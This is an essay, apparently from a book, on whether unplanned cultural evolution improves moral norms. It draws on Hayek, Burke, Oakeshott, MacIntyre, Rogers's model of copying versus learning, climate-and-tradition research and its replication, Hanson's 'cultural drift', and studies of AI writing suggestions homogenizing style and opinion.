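Some critics call Hayek "Panglossian", after Voltaire's Dr. Pangloss, who insisted that this is the best of all possible worlds. In *Hayek contra Pangloss on Evolutionary Systems* (1998), the economist Glen Whitman replies that evolution could be expected to produce the best possible result only with unlimited time and an unchanging environment. Living things have had neither. Humans still have ear muscles that once helped their ancestors locate sounds, and the remnants of a tail. If cultural evolution works similarly, we should expect some norms to be useless or harmful.

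Whitman also quotes Hayek's earlier books. In 1960 Hayek wrote that a nation may destroy itself by its moral beliefs. In 1973 he wrote that a society with evolved law still needs some legislation, and that principles of justice may require revising whole sections of case law. According to *The Freiburg Workshop (4)*, some readers suspect that Hayek's editor wrote much of *The Fatal Conceit*, but these earlier passages show that the disclaimer about survival was not new.

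Andy Denis, in *Was Hayek a Panglossian evolutionary theorist?*, replies that the passages Whitman cites confirm the charge when read in context. He links Hayek's preference for leaving the economy alone to Hayek's theory of group selection, which Denis thinks is mistaken. Whitman and Denis disagree partly about what "Panglossian" means. Hayek plainly did not think that every surviving norm is good, but he had much more faith in the process that produces norms. He wrote that he always had to smile when books on evolution ended by calling on human reason to take control.

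This faith requires only that selection sort good norms from bad more reliably than the people who would replace it. The earlier calculation about Burke's presumption applies here. If 60 percent of old norms are good, a reformer who judges norms correctly 55 percent of the time will be wrong slightly more often than right when she condemns one, so people would do better to keep it. If she judges correctly 80 percent of the time, she will be right about 73 percent of the time when she condemns one.

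In this simple case, people should defer to an old norm only if its survival is a more reliable sign of whether it is good than the critic's judgment is. Hayek had good reason to doubt planners who wanted to redesign a whole society at once, since they could hardly foresee the effects. Opponents of footbinding were in a much stronger position, because they could see the injuries and point to families in the rest of the world who managed without the practice.

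### Freedom to leave

Hayek blamed force for some of the bad results of cultural evolution, implying that survival is better evidence that a norm is good where people use less force. If people can see others living differently and can join them without losing much, a norm that makes its followers miserable will tend to lose them. The norms that keep their followers probably suit them at least as well as the alternatives they know about.

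Vanberg later defended the market in this way. He thought that it prevailed because it offered "a more attractive environment" than the alternatives, even though it frustrates some human desires, such as the wish to live in a small group with common purposes. Hayek wrote that people usually choose civilization when they have the choice. But conquest has also decided which norms survive. *The Freiburg Workshop (4)* suggests that Western Europe might never have developed liberal institutions if the Ottoman Empire had conquered it. A norm that spreads through conquest may have helped the army to win, but its spread doesn't show whether people would have chosen it.

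Moving away is also difficult, and people who move leave a whole way of life rather than a single norm. Emigrants give up land, relatives and often their language, so many people may stay even though they dislike much of how they live, and those who leave may like most of what they give up. In 1835 a Chinese family who objected to footbinding could have moved to the next county and found that parents there bound their daughters' feet too.

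Freedom to leave does most to make a norm's survival evidence that the norm is good when the people who can leave are the ones who bear the harm. If a monastery lets novices leave before they take their vows and has still attracted enough of them for centuries, its rule probably suits those who stay. The long survival of a custom that parents impose on small girls, or masters on slaves, is much weaker evidence, because the people with most reason to leave have never been able to.

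## How values change within a tradition

Hayek, Burke and Oakeshott all expected norms to change but did not believe that change is always for the better, so they need to explain how a change that nobody planned as a whole can be an improvement. Critics have long doubted that Hayek can do so. *Hayek and the Forces of History* asks whether his theory implies that people must "remain quiescent" before cultural evolution, and *F. A. Hayek and the Rebirth of Classical Liberalism* discusses the similar charge that it entails "blind submission" to whatever an unplanned process produces. Hayek denied that any tradition is sacred and thought people could criticize any norm, provided they judged it by other norms.

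### Hayek: testing one rule by the rest

In *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, Hayek used the term immanent criticism for criticism that stays within a system of rules. A critic examines how well one rule fits the others, which she accepts for now without asking for their justification. She may question one of those later, but she can't question all of them at once. Nobody understands the whole system well enough to rebuild it, so people can only, in Hayek's words, "tinker with parts of a given whole".

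In Hayek's sense, rules fit together if people who obey them rarely come into conflict in the conditions they actually face, so two rules that work well together in one environment may clash in another. Even logically inconsistent rules can fit together if everyone knows which takes priority. Hayek thought that all real moral problems are caused by conflicts between rules, usually because people are unsure which rule matters more. As people settle such cases, their rules become more definite and suit their circumstances better.

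His example is a custom that lets landowners drain water onto their neighbors' fields. One owner breaks with the custom and prevents the run-off from her land. Her neighbors' plans now fail less often, so other owners may adopt her rule. This is an improvement in a fairly clear sense, since people can rely on one another more than before.

Like the moneylender's innovation, such a change begins when one person departs from a rule. Postema points out in *Nature as First Custom* that, on Hayek's account, this requires penalties mild enough that people sometimes risk them.

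The run-off example is an easy case because one owner can improve matters alone. Hayek saw little point in showing that a rule would be better if everybody adopted it when nobody has the power to make that happen. Chinese parents who disliked footbinding were in that position until the reformers organized their pledges. *The Evolution of Order and the Role of the Individual*, a comment on *The Fatal Conceit*, identifies another test in Hayek's work that would allow such organizing. A proposal fails this test if it requires knowledge or coordinating power that nobody has. The pledge societies pass, while a plan to redesign a whole economy probably doesn't. The comment says the test gives little help, however, with the many smaller changes that people propose every year.

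New facts can also undermine a rule. Hayek wrote in *The Fatal Conceit* that "new factual knowledge" had removed some of the foundation of traditional sexual morality. He expected substantial changes and favored experiment. He may have had contraception in mind. If a ban on sex before marriage mainly prevented the birth of children whom nobody would support, reliable contraception removes much of the reason for it, even though the other rules have not changed.

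Hayek's attitude to change separates him from many of the people who quote him. In *Why I Am Not a Conservative*, he called the tendency to reject well-supported new knowledge the most objectionable feature of conservatism. If a moral belief depends on a factual mistake, he thought, it is "hardly moral" to defend it by refusing to face the facts. He also complained that conservatives admire unplanned growth only when it happened in the past, and that they use government to hold back current changes. He accepted the case for caution about rapid changes to institutions, but he opposed using force to protect a moral ideal against people whose conduct does not interfere with others.

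In the same essay, Hayek urged people to let change run its course even when they cannot predict where it will lead, yet he also wrote that a liberal must ask first "where we should move". These remarks are compatible if he meant moving toward a political framework that leaves people free and lets their morals develop within it. On that reading, he had a definite view about which conditions produce good changes in values, but said much less about which changes are good.

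### Oakeshott: following a hint

Oakeshott argued in "Political Education", his 1951 inaugural lecture at the London School of Economics (reprinted in King 1978, *The Study of Politics*), that a society's customs, laws and institutions form a pattern that is never complete. Some of them hint at arrangements that people have not yet made. He called these hints "intimations" and described politics as the "pursuit of intimations". A reformer has to convince others that the hint is there and that the time has come to act on it.

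Oakeshott's example was the legal standing of women. British women gradually gained many rights that men had, such as wives' right to own property, while the law still barred them from voting for Parliament. Oakeshott thought the only cogent reason for giving them the vote was that they had already been enfranchised "in all or most other important respects". He dismissed arguments from natural right or justice as irrelevant, or as disguised versions of this one.

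Fuller (2023) recalls that the phrase "pursuit of intimations" attracted much criticism, and that Oakeshott replied in an appendix when he republished the lecture in 1962. Some critics had objected that he offered no standard for telling good proposals from bad. He answered with the example of a barrister who tells an appeal court that his client's damages are too low. The barrister argues that the award is out of line with current libel awards, rather than simply calling it a glaring injustice. This standard comes from the practice itself, and applying it takes the practical knowledge that Oakeshott thought no rulebook could supply.

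Oakeshott's account explains the last steps of a reform better than the first. When the law gave a wife's earnings to her husband and universities admitted only men, a reformer had few existing rights to argue from, though women had at least as much reason to complain as they did later. Oakeshott could reply that the law already hinted at reform, since unmarried women could own property. But such hints are likely to be faintest where a society treats people worst, so his method would help those people least.

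### Burke: changing in order to keep

Burke wrote in the *Reflections* that a state "without the means of some change" cannot conserve itself. His model was the English Revolution of 1688. King James II, a Catholic whom many Protestants feared, fled, and Parliament gave the crown to his Protestant daughter Mary and her husband William. In Burke's telling, the English repaired the damaged part of their constitution with the parts that were still sound. They kept Parliament, the courts and a hereditary monarchy, and departed from the normal line of succession only as far as they had to.

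A reformer in Burke's sense starts from a particular grievance and asks what people would lose if nothing changed. A change is an improvement if it removes the grievance and keeps what they value in the institution. Burke was therefore more of a reformer than his reputation suggests. Hayek, who called himself an "Old Whig", insisted that Burke had remained an Old Whig to the end.

### Three verdicts on the caged hen

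In many countries people still largely let farmers decide how closely to confine their hens, though they would report a neighbor who confined a dog as closely. The three accounts lead to different conclusions about this norm.

Oakeshott's account is the most useful to a reformer. She can point to laws that protect dogs, horses and laboratory animals, and argue that people already feel a sympathy they have not fully acted on. If concern for animals keeps growing, the same reasoning might eventually lead people to stop farming animals altogether.

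Hayek wrote that the ultimate test of rules is whether they make different people's actions compatible. The norm of caging hens seems to pass this test, though a critic could cite the rule against cruelty. Caging a hen doesn't interfere with anyone's plans, except perhaps when the manure pollutes the water of neighbors downstream. Hayek would leave objectors free to refuse the eggs and to persuade other people. He would also expect everyone to face new evidence about what hens feel, since some people may accept the cages only because they believe that hens feel very little.

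A follower of Burke would ask how old the norm is. People have kept hens for thousands of years, but farmers began using large indoor cage systems only in the twentieth century. The presumption in favor of tradition therefore applies to the older ways of keeping hens, so Burke's follower would probably want to restore them, and would resist a campaign to end animal farming.

None of the three men discussed this case, so these are applications of their ideas. The accounts disagree about whether anything is wrong, and Oakeshott's reformer would stop at a different point from Burke's. On each account, the hen's suffering counts only to the extent that people already hold a norm or belief that gives it weight.

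### Contrary hints and shared errors

Noticing that two norms conflict does not show which one to give up, because people can usually remove the incoherence in more than one way. Parliament could have made the legal position of women more consistent by taking back their property rights, and a country could treat hens and dogs alike by repealing its laws against cruelty to dogs.

Oakeshott replied that politics has no "mistake-proof manner of deciding", and that nothing else has one either. A physicist, for example, has no rule for choosing a promising line of research. The comparison is fair up to a point, but a physicist who chooses badly often finds out when the experiments fail, whereas a society that resolves a moral conflict wrongly often gets no such correction.

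To break the tie, Hayek would favor the rule that better supports an open society, in which each person counts as an individual and the same rules apply to everyone. But he acknowledged that we can defend this moral system as superior to others only if we accept such a society as an aim. Immanent criticism cannot establish that aim, because it means judging rules by how well they serve an aim people already have. Burke's account has a similar gap, because the Jacobites, who stayed loyal to James, thought strict hereditary succession was what the English most needed to preserve.

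If everyone in a society shares an error, its members may have no norm with which to criticize it. Hayek accepted a startling version of this in his example of an old man, from a people he called the Eskimo, whose group leaves him behind to die at the start of the winter migration. The group acted as its morals required and with the approval of the man, who is now unconscious. Hayek thought it "clearly morally wrong" to revive him, unless the rescuer could move him to a different society and provide for him there. The judgment depends partly on the group's circumstances, since it might not survive the journey if it had to carry its dying members. But by the same reasoning, an outsider would have to think carefully before helping a slave whom everyone, including the slave, regarded as rightly enslaved.

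Few real societies are unanimous about their norms. When Aristotle defended slavery in the *Politics*, he was answering people who held that it was contrary to nature. An Athenian critic of slavery could therefore draw on an existing argument, yet the criticism did not prevail in the ancient world. This suggests that such criticism usually fails because most people give little weight to dissenters and to those whom a norm harms. Dissenters can use immanent criticism to challenge a norm, but it gives others no reason to listen if the norm keeps most people's plans running smoothly.

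### Ideas from outside

Missionaries and foreign examples helped to end footbinding. If traditions often change because of outsiders, an account of how people develop their own norms may leave out much of why norms change.

Hayek welcomed foreign ideas. He thought that calling an idea un-British or un-German was no argument against it, and that a vicious ideal was no better for having come from a compatriot. In his theory, outsiders can be a source of new practices for people to try.

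Oakeshott was more guarded. He thought that studying other societies can bring out neglected parts of one's own tradition, but he called it corrupting to search the world for the best practices and combine them. People can use a foreign idea only if they can assimilate it, and he compared them to a hungry man with a tin-opener. The man is really saved by somebody else's knowledge of how to cook, which he can use only because he is not entirely ignorant himself. The end of footbinding fits this view quite well, because the pledges worked by appealing to what Chinese families already cared about, such as a daughter's marriage and the family's honor.

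But Oakeshott stretched the point to cover almost every political change. He held that even the Norman Conquest of England and the Russian Revolution took place within existing traditions, and that Lenin's supporters modified Russian circumstances instead of carrying out an abstract design. He defended this as a description of what politicians actually succeed in doing, whatever they believe they are doing. If that is so, pursuing an intimation cannot be what makes a change good, because people who make terrible changes pursue intimations too. King remarks that Oakeshott is "more normative than he is himself disposed to admit". The lecture's advice that reformers look for what people already half accept is persuasive, and so is its claim that revolutions never start from nothing, but neither provides a way to tell whether a change is an improvement.

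### MacIntyre: a tradition as an argument

In *After Virtue* (1981), the Scottish-born philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre defined a living tradition as an argument that people carry on over generations, partly about which goods the tradition exists to pursue. This is nearly the opposite of Oakeshott's view of politics as "a conversation, not an argument". People in universities, for example, have disagreed for centuries about whether universities should train professionals, preserve learning or discover new things, and their disagreement helps keep the institution alive. MacIntyre thought Burke was wrong to contrast tradition with reason, and wrote that a tradition that becomes Burkean is "always dying or dead".

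People can draw contrary conclusions from the same tradition, and MacIntyre tried to explain how one side could turn out to be right. In *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988), he wrote that people sometimes find problems their inherited beliefs cannot solve, and further work only uncovers more of them. He called this an epistemological crisis, a crisis about what they can claim to know. They get out of it by finding new ideas that solve the old problems, explain why the earlier beliefs failed, and still keep something central to the tradition.

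Sometimes the adherents of a tradition cannot solve its problems, but a rival tradition can, and can also explain why they got stuck. MacIntyre thought that they should then admit, by their own standards, that the rival is superior. Newton's physics won in roughly this way, by solving problems on which its predecessors had made no progress even in their own terms. People can therefore have rational grounds to accept that an outsider's ideas have defeated their tradition, without needing a neutral standard.

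This account gives a better test of improvement than the others do. A new norm is better than an old one if the people who adopt it can explain what went wrong before, and if those who held the old norm could recognize the explanation as an answer to their own difficulties. American opponents of slavery could meet much of this standard. They shared a Bible with the slaveholders, and they could attribute the slaveholders' reading of it to the money at stake. But most slaveholders never recognized the explanation, and slavery ended only after a civil war.

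A moral tradition may also never reach a crisis, because a society that doesn't listen to the people it harms may not notice that it has a problem. Somebody also has to understand both the tradition and its rival well enough to compare them. MacIntyre thought that this requires learning the rival tradition from within, much as a child learns a first language, which takes years even for people who want to do it.

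## When the world changes faster than tradition can adapt

All these ways of improving a tradition take time, whether people are settling a conflict between two rules or learning a rival tradition from within. Meanwhile, the conditions that a norm suited may change. We can use a simple model from the anthropologist Alan Rogers's *Does Biology Constrain Culture?* (1988) to work out how much change a tradition can withstand.

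### Learners and copiers

Rogers imagined a species, the snerdwump, whose surroundings are always in one of two states. Snerdwumps have two possible behaviors, each right in only one state. A snerdwump gains *b* from the right behavior and loses *b* from the wrong one. A learner investigates its surroundings and always finds the right behavior, but the effort uses up *c*, leaving it with *b* − *c*. A copier imitates a randomly chosen member of the previous generation and doesn't lose *c*.

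In each generation, a shock occurs with probability *u*, after which the two states are equally likely. Half of all shocks therefore leave conditions unchanged, so conditions change with probability *u*/2.

A copier's behavior traces back, perhaps through many other copiers, to someone who learned it. The behavior is still right if there has been no shock since then, but after a shock it is no better than a guess and is worth nothing on average. Let *s* be the share of copiers in the population. The chance that the original learner lived *t* generations ago is *s*^(*t* − 1) × (1 − *s*), and the chance of no shock since then is (1 − *u*)^*t*. Multiplying these and summing over every *t* gives a copier's average payoff as *b*(1 − *s*)(1 − *u*) / (1 − *s*(1 − *u*)).

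Suppose *b* is 10, *c* is 2 and *u* is 0.1. Learners always get 8. The first few copiers get 9 because nearly everyone they imitate is a learner. Copying therefore spreads, but as it does, copiers increasingly imitate other copiers and their information gets older. If 90 percent of the population copied, copiers would average 4.7. The two types do equally well when 56 percent copy, and the population settles there. In general, the share of copiers settles at *s* = (*c*/*b* − *u*) / ((1 − *u*)(*c*/*b*)), and nobody copies once *u* reaches *c*/*b*.

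| Chance of a shock per generation | Share who copy | Share who behave rightly | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 92% | 91% | 8 |
| 5% | 79% | 92% | 8 |
| 10% | 56% | 94% | 8 |
| 20% | 0% | 100% | 8 |

Tradition works well when conditions are steady. Nine in ten copiers behave correctly in each of the first three rows, even though they have investigated nothing.

So much copying slows adaptation when conditions change. If 92 percent of people copy and conditions change after a long calm, 8 percent of the next generation behave in the way that suits the new conditions, and 16 percent of the one after that. Half the population catches up after about eight generations. If only 56 percent copy, more than two-thirds have caught up by the second generation.

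A lasting increase in the pace of change does more damage. If the chance of a shock rises from 2 to 20 percent per generation while 92 percent of the population still copies, copiers will eventually behave rightly only about 62 percent of the time, and their average payoff will fall from 8 to about 2.5. They would do much better learning for themselves, but Rogers assumed that the tendency to copy is inherited and changes slowly, so for a long time most of the population would keep following a tradition that had served their ancestors well.

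Rogers also calculated that for 90 percent of individuals to copy others while 95 percent behave correctly, conditions would have to stay the same for an average of 162 generations, or nearly 4,700 years for humans.

### When copying pays

The last column of the table shows that the average payoff is 8 in every row, including the row in which nobody copies. Researchers call this Rogers's paradox. Copying spreads because it saves each copier the cost of learning, but the copied information gets worse as more people copy, until copying has no advantage. The economist Nathan Nunn reports in *History as evolution* that later theorists found the same result in a large class of models in which copying does nothing except save that cost. Rogers's paradox closely resembles Vermeule's Burkean paradox.

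Yet people do gain from what earlier generations worked out. Rogers concluded that if human culture helps people adapt, the reason must be something missing from his model, and he suggested several candidates. His copiers choose whom to imitate at random, so successful individuals have no more influence than others. They don't improve what they copy, and they don't decide whether to copy or learn for themselves based on how good the available information is.

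Suppose that testing a copied behavior lowers a person's payoff by 0.5, and that people investigate only if the behavior fails. If everyone does this, each generation inherits behavior that was right for the previous one, and has to investigate only when a change in conditions has made it wrong. When *u* is 0.1, people investigate 5 percent of the time, so the average payoff is 10 − 0.5 − (0.05 × 2), or 9.4. When *u* is 0.2, it is 9.3. People who copy and check do better than people who only learn, even at a rate of change that would eliminate copying without checks.

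People can also build on what they copy. Boyd and Richerson (1996) found little evidence that other species do this. Young rats, for example, come to like a food after smelling it on another rat's fur, but any rat could have acquired that preference by itself. Humans add to what they inherit, and after enough generations they have techniques that no one could have invented in a lifetime. Nunn treats this accumulation as a second benefit of culture, separate from the saving in effort.

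Both remedies depend on someone being able to tell whether a practice works. Where that is hard to check, as with preparing cassava or raising children, the situation is closer to the original model, in which tradition decays unless enough people do the full work of finding out for themselves.

Individual learning may not be enough to keep norms up to date. Rogers warned that his model is "probably a poor guide" to social behavior, because the success of a social behavior depends on what others do. A Chinese father who found out that footbinding was harmful would still have had reason to bind his daughter's feet while other families kept the practice. Learners in the model update tradition by acting on what they discover, but people who would lose by abandoning a harmful norm alone also have to persuade others to abandon it with them.

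### Steady climates and respect for tradition

The model predicts that people will rely less on tradition where conditions vary more from one generation to the next. The economists Paola Giuliano and Nunn (2021) tested this with climate records in *Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change*. They chose climate because human activity did not appreciably affect it before 1900. Wealth or invention would have been a poorer measure of change because a society's attitude to tradition may influence both.

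Scientists can estimate past temperatures around the world from tree rings, ice cores, corals and similar evidence. Giuliano and Nunn divided the years from 500 to 1900 into seventy 20-year generations and calculated how much each region's average temperature varied across them. They matched these figures to the ancestral lands of nearly 1,300 ethnic groups and, through those groups, to the people now living in each country. In the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, people had rated from 1 to 6 how much they resembled someone who thinks it important to follow the customs of their family or religion.

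People cared less about tradition in countries whose populations' ancestors had lived through more variable climates. A difference of one standard deviation in climate variability went with a difference of 0.2 points on the scale, or 36 percent of a standard deviation between countries, after accounting for income, distance from the equator and some features of the ancestral societies. Among people of different ethnic groups in the same country, the difference was only about 5 percent of a standard deviation, which suggests that something else may explain part of the contrast between countries.

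Giuliano and Nunn also found that customs tended to persist more where ancestral climates had varied less. In the country with the steadiest ancestral climate, women's employment that was 10 percentage points higher in 1970 predicted employment nearly 7 points higher in 2012. In the country with the most variable one, it predicted no difference. Polygamy and marriage between cousins followed the same pattern.

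Since present-day climate might affect behavior directly, the researchers compared children of immigrants living in the same American cities. On average, 32 percent of married women with a foreign-born mother had a husband whose family came from the mother's country. This figure was about 4 percentage points lower for each additional standard deviation of climate variability in that country. The share of Americans who spoke their ancestral language at home averaged 12 percent, and it was 3 points lower for the same increase in variability.

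These individual-level results are less secure than they first looked. Bertoli, Clerc and colleagues (2024) published a replication, also titled *Understanding cultural persistence and change*, that compared the original paper's description of its methods with its code and found 26 mistakes. In one, the original study recorded children under five as not speaking an Indigenous language, although the American census asked about language only for people aged five and over. When the replicators corrected what they could, 9 of the 17 main estimates were no longer distinguishable from zero. The results on marriage hardly changed, but five of the seven on speaking a foreign language at home lost their statistical significance.

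Giuliano and Nunn (2024) maintain in their reply, *A Note on "Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change"*, that their tables are correct. They also defend their choice of whom to include and report that their conclusions hold under each alternative. The replicators did not re-examine the comparison between countries, so the pattern it found still stands, but a correlation among about 75 countries is modest support for a theory about fourteen centuries.

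If the pattern is real, it both supports and weakens the case for undesigned change. Societies apparently can learn how far to trust tradition without anyone planning it, but they pass this trust on as part of the tradition. People whose ancestors farmed in stable climates still tend to value custom highly, even though schooling, cities and telephones have since transformed the conditions they live in. They seem to be like the snerdwumps who kept copying at the old rate after change sped up.

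### Variety as raw material

A population also needs different practices to choose among. In the earlier calculation about a village with two customs, the better custom spreads fastest when the village is evenly divided. People cannot copy a better practice if nobody they meet follows one, however much they want to improve.

Galor, Klemp and Wainstock (2026), in *Cultural Evolution*, give internal diversity a role in a theory of how cultures came to differ. In their account, when people moved to new regions or their economies changed, their inherited traits no longer suited their conditions. Parents then passed on adjusted traits, neighbors borrowed from one another, and groups with better-suited traits grew. They argue that prehistoric populations' capacity to adapt varied with their internal diversity, and that the descendants of more diverse populations remain more culturally diverse today.

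In an earlier paper, *Roots of Cultural Diversity*, Galor, Klemp and Wainstock reported that societies whose ancestors migrated farther from Africa have less cultural diversity. A likely reason is that each group that moved on took only part of the variety of the group it left. Their evidence comes from folklore, music, and surveys of norms and attitudes.

These measures show how much cultures vary, but they are only indirect evidence of whether diverse societies adapted faster when conditions changed. The link from variety to adaptation therefore still rests mainly on theory. If the theory is right, a society that has lost its variety cannot quickly regain it when needed, because these differences go back many thousands of years.

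### Hanson's cultural drift

The economist Robin Hanson believes that the modern world has lost the conditions that once kept norms useful. In *Our Big Oops*, published on Overcoming Bias, he compares cultural evolution to driving. A driver stays on the road if the car's speed, the bends and the delays in steering all stay within limits. Cultures stay adaptive, meaning that they help the groups that hold them survive and grow, if there is enough variety and selection pressure to keep up with changes in outside conditions and in the norms themselves. Otherwise shared norms move away from what is adaptive and nothing brings them back, which Hanson calls cultural drift.

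A simple model combines the four conditions by tracking the gap between a norm and what would suit present conditions. In each generation, outside change shifts the gap by a random amount of typical size *e*, and changes in the norm itself shift it by a random amount of typical size *i*. Selection closes a fraction *k* of the inherited gap, and *k* is larger when variety is greater and selection harsher. In the long run, the gap has a typical size of √(*e*² + *i*²) / √(1 − (1 − *k*)²). If *e* and *i* are both 1 and *k* is one half, the typical gap is about 1.6. If *e* and *i* then rise to 3 and *k* falls to 0.01, it grows to about 9 within five generations and eventually to about 30.

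Hanson thinks that all four conditions have worsened over the last three hundred years. There used to be hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, which changed slowly. When one went badly wrong, war, famine or disease soon led to its replacement by its neighbors. The human population doubled about once in a thousand years, which he takes as a sign of how slowly conditions changed. The world economy now doubles in less than twenty years. Nations absorbed the peasant cultures, and a single worldwide elite culture has since absorbed much of what distinguished the nations. People now admire activists who campaign for large changes in norms, and cultures hardly ever die out. Selection now works mainly through some groups having more children than others, which takes centuries to have much effect.

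He thinks some cultural evolution still works. Technology and business practices are improving at record rates, because people can vary them one at a time. A shop can let customers scan their own purchases without asking the other shops in town. If this saves money, competitors copy it, and if thieves take advantage of it, the shop drops it or goes under. Shared norms lack these advantages, because anyone who departs from one alone is penalized, even if the change would be good for everyone.

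Hanson compares this difference to the one in biology between features that vary easily among members of a species and features that define the species. Defining features evolve faster when there are many small species, because whole species then compete. By analogy, a world with one dominant culture will be good at improving its payment systems but bad at improving its norms about marriage or work.

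This account explains well why the Hayekian argument is most convincing for commerce, but it too readily treats deliberate reformers as noise. Hanson says the changes activists push for are mostly unrelated to adaptive pressures. Some surely are, but the opponents of footbinding were responding to harm they could see. In the arithmetic, such people add to *k*, because they notice the gap and help to close it. Hanson does not settle the empirical question of whether modern campaigning adds more to *i* or to *k*, and the answer probably differs from one campaign to the next.

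### Falling fertility as a test

Hanson thinks fertility is the most plausible case of cultural drift. Women in most rich countries now have fewer than 2.1 children each, roughly the number needed to keep a population steady. At 1.4 children, each generation is two-thirds the size of the last, and after five generations it is about 13 percent of the original size. He expects the world's population and economy to peak fairly soon and then decline, and innovation to slow almost to a halt. If adaptive norms are those that help a group last and grow, norms that keep fertility this low for long cannot be adaptive.

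It is harder to show that drift caused the decline in fertility, because part of the decline looks like a sensible response to new conditions. When many children died young, parents might need six births to see two or three children grow up, and now they need only two or three. This can explain a fall to about two children, but not a fall well below that.

Family size also fits awkwardly with Hanson's distinction between practices that individuals can vary and norms that they cannot, since a couple need nobody's permission to have a fourth child. He could answer that shared norms account for much of the difficulty of having a large family, since it is hard to start a family early, or to raise five children cheaply, where everyone expects long schooling and two careers. That seems right, but it may matter more that learners copy people who are rich or admired, and neither wealth nor fame depends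 on having many descendants.

The timing also makes the evidence hard to interpret. Hanson says that differences in fertility take centuries to have their effect, and very low birth rates have lasted only a few generations. Today's figures would look the same whether selection had stopped working or was working at its usual slow pace. His forecast suggests that it is still working. He notes that insular religious groups such as the Amish and the Haredim (strictly observant Jews) have been doubling every twenty years, and he expects them to dominate the world within a few centuries. A group that doubled every twenty years would grow about a thousandfold in two hundred years, so the arithmetic works if the growth continues. But that would take ten doublings, and the group would find it harder to stay separate from everyone else as it grew.

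If these groups did take over, selection would have corrected the norm. Hanson thinks the correction would not last, because the new majority would eventually become rich and peaceful and start drifting too. His other examples include mental illness, drug addiction, over-regulation, and overspending on education and medicine. These are weaker evidence still, because people disagree about whether they are as bad as he thinks, and each may have causes other than norms.

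Low fertility therefore shows that a norm can move far from what is adaptive before selection visibly responds, but not yet that the process has broken down.

### Adaptive norms and good norms

Hanson gives a reason to want adaptive norms. He grants that people may not care whether their behavior is adaptive if it achieves their other goals, but argues that "maladaptive lineages go away", so anyone who wants to achieve something through their descendants needs those descendants to exist.

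This is a good reason to treat survival as a requirement, but not to treat it as the goal or to prefer the norms that help a group grow fastest. Values can also last without descendants. Celibate religious orders have kept their way of life going for many centuries by recruiting other people's children. A value that attracts many outsiders can therefore survive low fertility among those who hold it, as long as somebody keeps having children.

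Hanson's own list of changes shows that adaptive norms and good norms can differ widely. He suggests that people freed from harsh selection are returning to the habits of foragers, with more leisure, travel and democracy and less war and dominance, but also with less self-control and fewer children. Many people would welcome several of these changes. If drift produced them, it has sometimes improved norms, and stronger selection might reverse those improvements.

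Rapid adaptation can also make norms worse. Giuliano and Nunn mention the Puritans who settled Providence Island, off the coast of Nicaragua, in the early seventeenth century. In their new surroundings, they soon abandoned their traditional values, which would have guided them better, and took up large-scale slavery and privateering (licensed piracy). But changing conditions have also weakened bad traditions. According to research that Giuliano and Nunn cite, anti-Semitic attitudes in Germany persisted for some six hundred years, though less strongly in towns with more trade or a more dynamic economy.

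The remedies Hanson considers show how much suffering selection used to involve. Dividing the world into many insular groups would restore variety, but it would slow innovation and be hard to enforce. Reviving poverty, war and disease might restore selection pressure, at what he calls "obviously severe costs". He thinks human-level AI would add to that pressure only if AI systems were free to develop their own cultures. He finds none of these options attractive and doubts that they would work. Anyone who defends undesigned change by appealing to cultural selection has to explain what will do the selecting now that famine and conquest do less of it. Migration and imitation do much less harm, but they favor what people find attractive, which may not be what keeps a group going.

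### What the defense needs

Undesigned change preserves and updates the knowledge in norms only if the outside world changes slowly enough for people to see a norm's results while those results still matter. People also have to live in different enough ways to compare the results, and those who see that a norm is doing harm must be able to act on that knowledge.

A tradition that gets good feedback can cope with rapid change. Business practices improve quickly in a fast-changing economy because firms differ and their losses show up within months. Similarly, the snerdwumps who checked what they copied lost almost nothing when the pace of change doubled. Without such feedback, a tradition needs long periods of stability, and most moral norms get little feedback. They could still accumulate useful knowledge when people lived in many separate villages and grandchildren lived much as their grandparents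 had. They are much less likely to do so now that conditions can change several times within one lifetime.

These differences matter more than a norm's age. Online sellers developed norms about refunds and honest descriptions in only a few decades, but buyers leave ratings, dishonest sellers lose business, and rival sites try different rules. The norm that grown children look after their aging parents is ancient and has probably served many societies well, but it took shape when few people lived long after they stopped working and most children settled nearby. Many parents now live for decades after retirement, often far from their children, and a family learns whether its arrangements were wise only once it is too late to change them. The old norm may still be right, but its long history under other conditions is weak evidence that it is.

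## What AI changes in how norms evolve

Until recently, cultures evolved only through people inventing practices, copying one another and living with the results. AI systems now suggest words, ideas and decisions to many people, and some writers expect AI to take over much of this process. Researchers have measured some of AI's effects on people's writing and opinions, mostly in single sessions. These experiments do not cover norms that a community enforces, so any claim about what AI will do to norms also relies on theory.

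### Whether AI makes people's writing more alike

A community can improve its norms only if some of its members do things differently from the rest. Writing is an imperfect stand-in for a way of life, but researchers can measure how much it varies. For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha recruited 60 people from India and 58 from the United States who had always lived in their own country. Each wrote four short pieces in English, three about a favorite food, public figure and festival, and one asking a boss for two weeks' leave. Some writers, chosen at random, saw suggestions of up to ten words from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which they could accept by pressing a key.

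The researchers then converted each piece into a list of numbers representing its meaning and calculated how similar the Indian and American pieces were, on a scale from −1 to 1. They also trained a simple program to guess a writer's country from the same numbers.

| Measure | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity of Indian and American pieces | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Correct guesses of the writer's country, all pieces | 90.6% | 83.5% |
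| Correct guesses of the writer's country, emails only | 82.9% | 60% |
| Indians who chose an Indian public figure | 54% | 44% |

For the emails written with AI, the program did little better than always guessing "Indian", which would have been right 55 percent of the time. The suggestions moved Indian writing toward American writing more than the reverse, though both shifts were small. GPT-4o's first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for a food and Christmas for a festival. Indians who wrote about Diwali without suggestions mentioned details such as worshipping the goddess Laxmi, while those with suggestions tended to write about sweets, gifts and family gatherings. Better grammar does not explain the convergence, because the suggestions reduced errors by a similar amount for Indians and Americans.

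The samples were small, and the difference in the choice of public figures could easily be due to chance. The Indian writers also came from an international website for paid tasks, so they may have known American culture better than most Indians do.

Language models can also change what people argue. Abdulhai, White and colleagues asked 100 people in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness (*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, 2026). They barred 45 from using AI and let the other 55 use a small OpenAI model however they liked. About half of the 55 let it write much of the essay. These heavy users took a neutral position 69 percent more often than the people without AI. They felt their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, yet they were just as satisfied with them. Those who used the model lightly, or only for information, wrote essays much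 like those of people without AI. But the participants chose how much to use it, so people with no strong opinion may have relied on it more.
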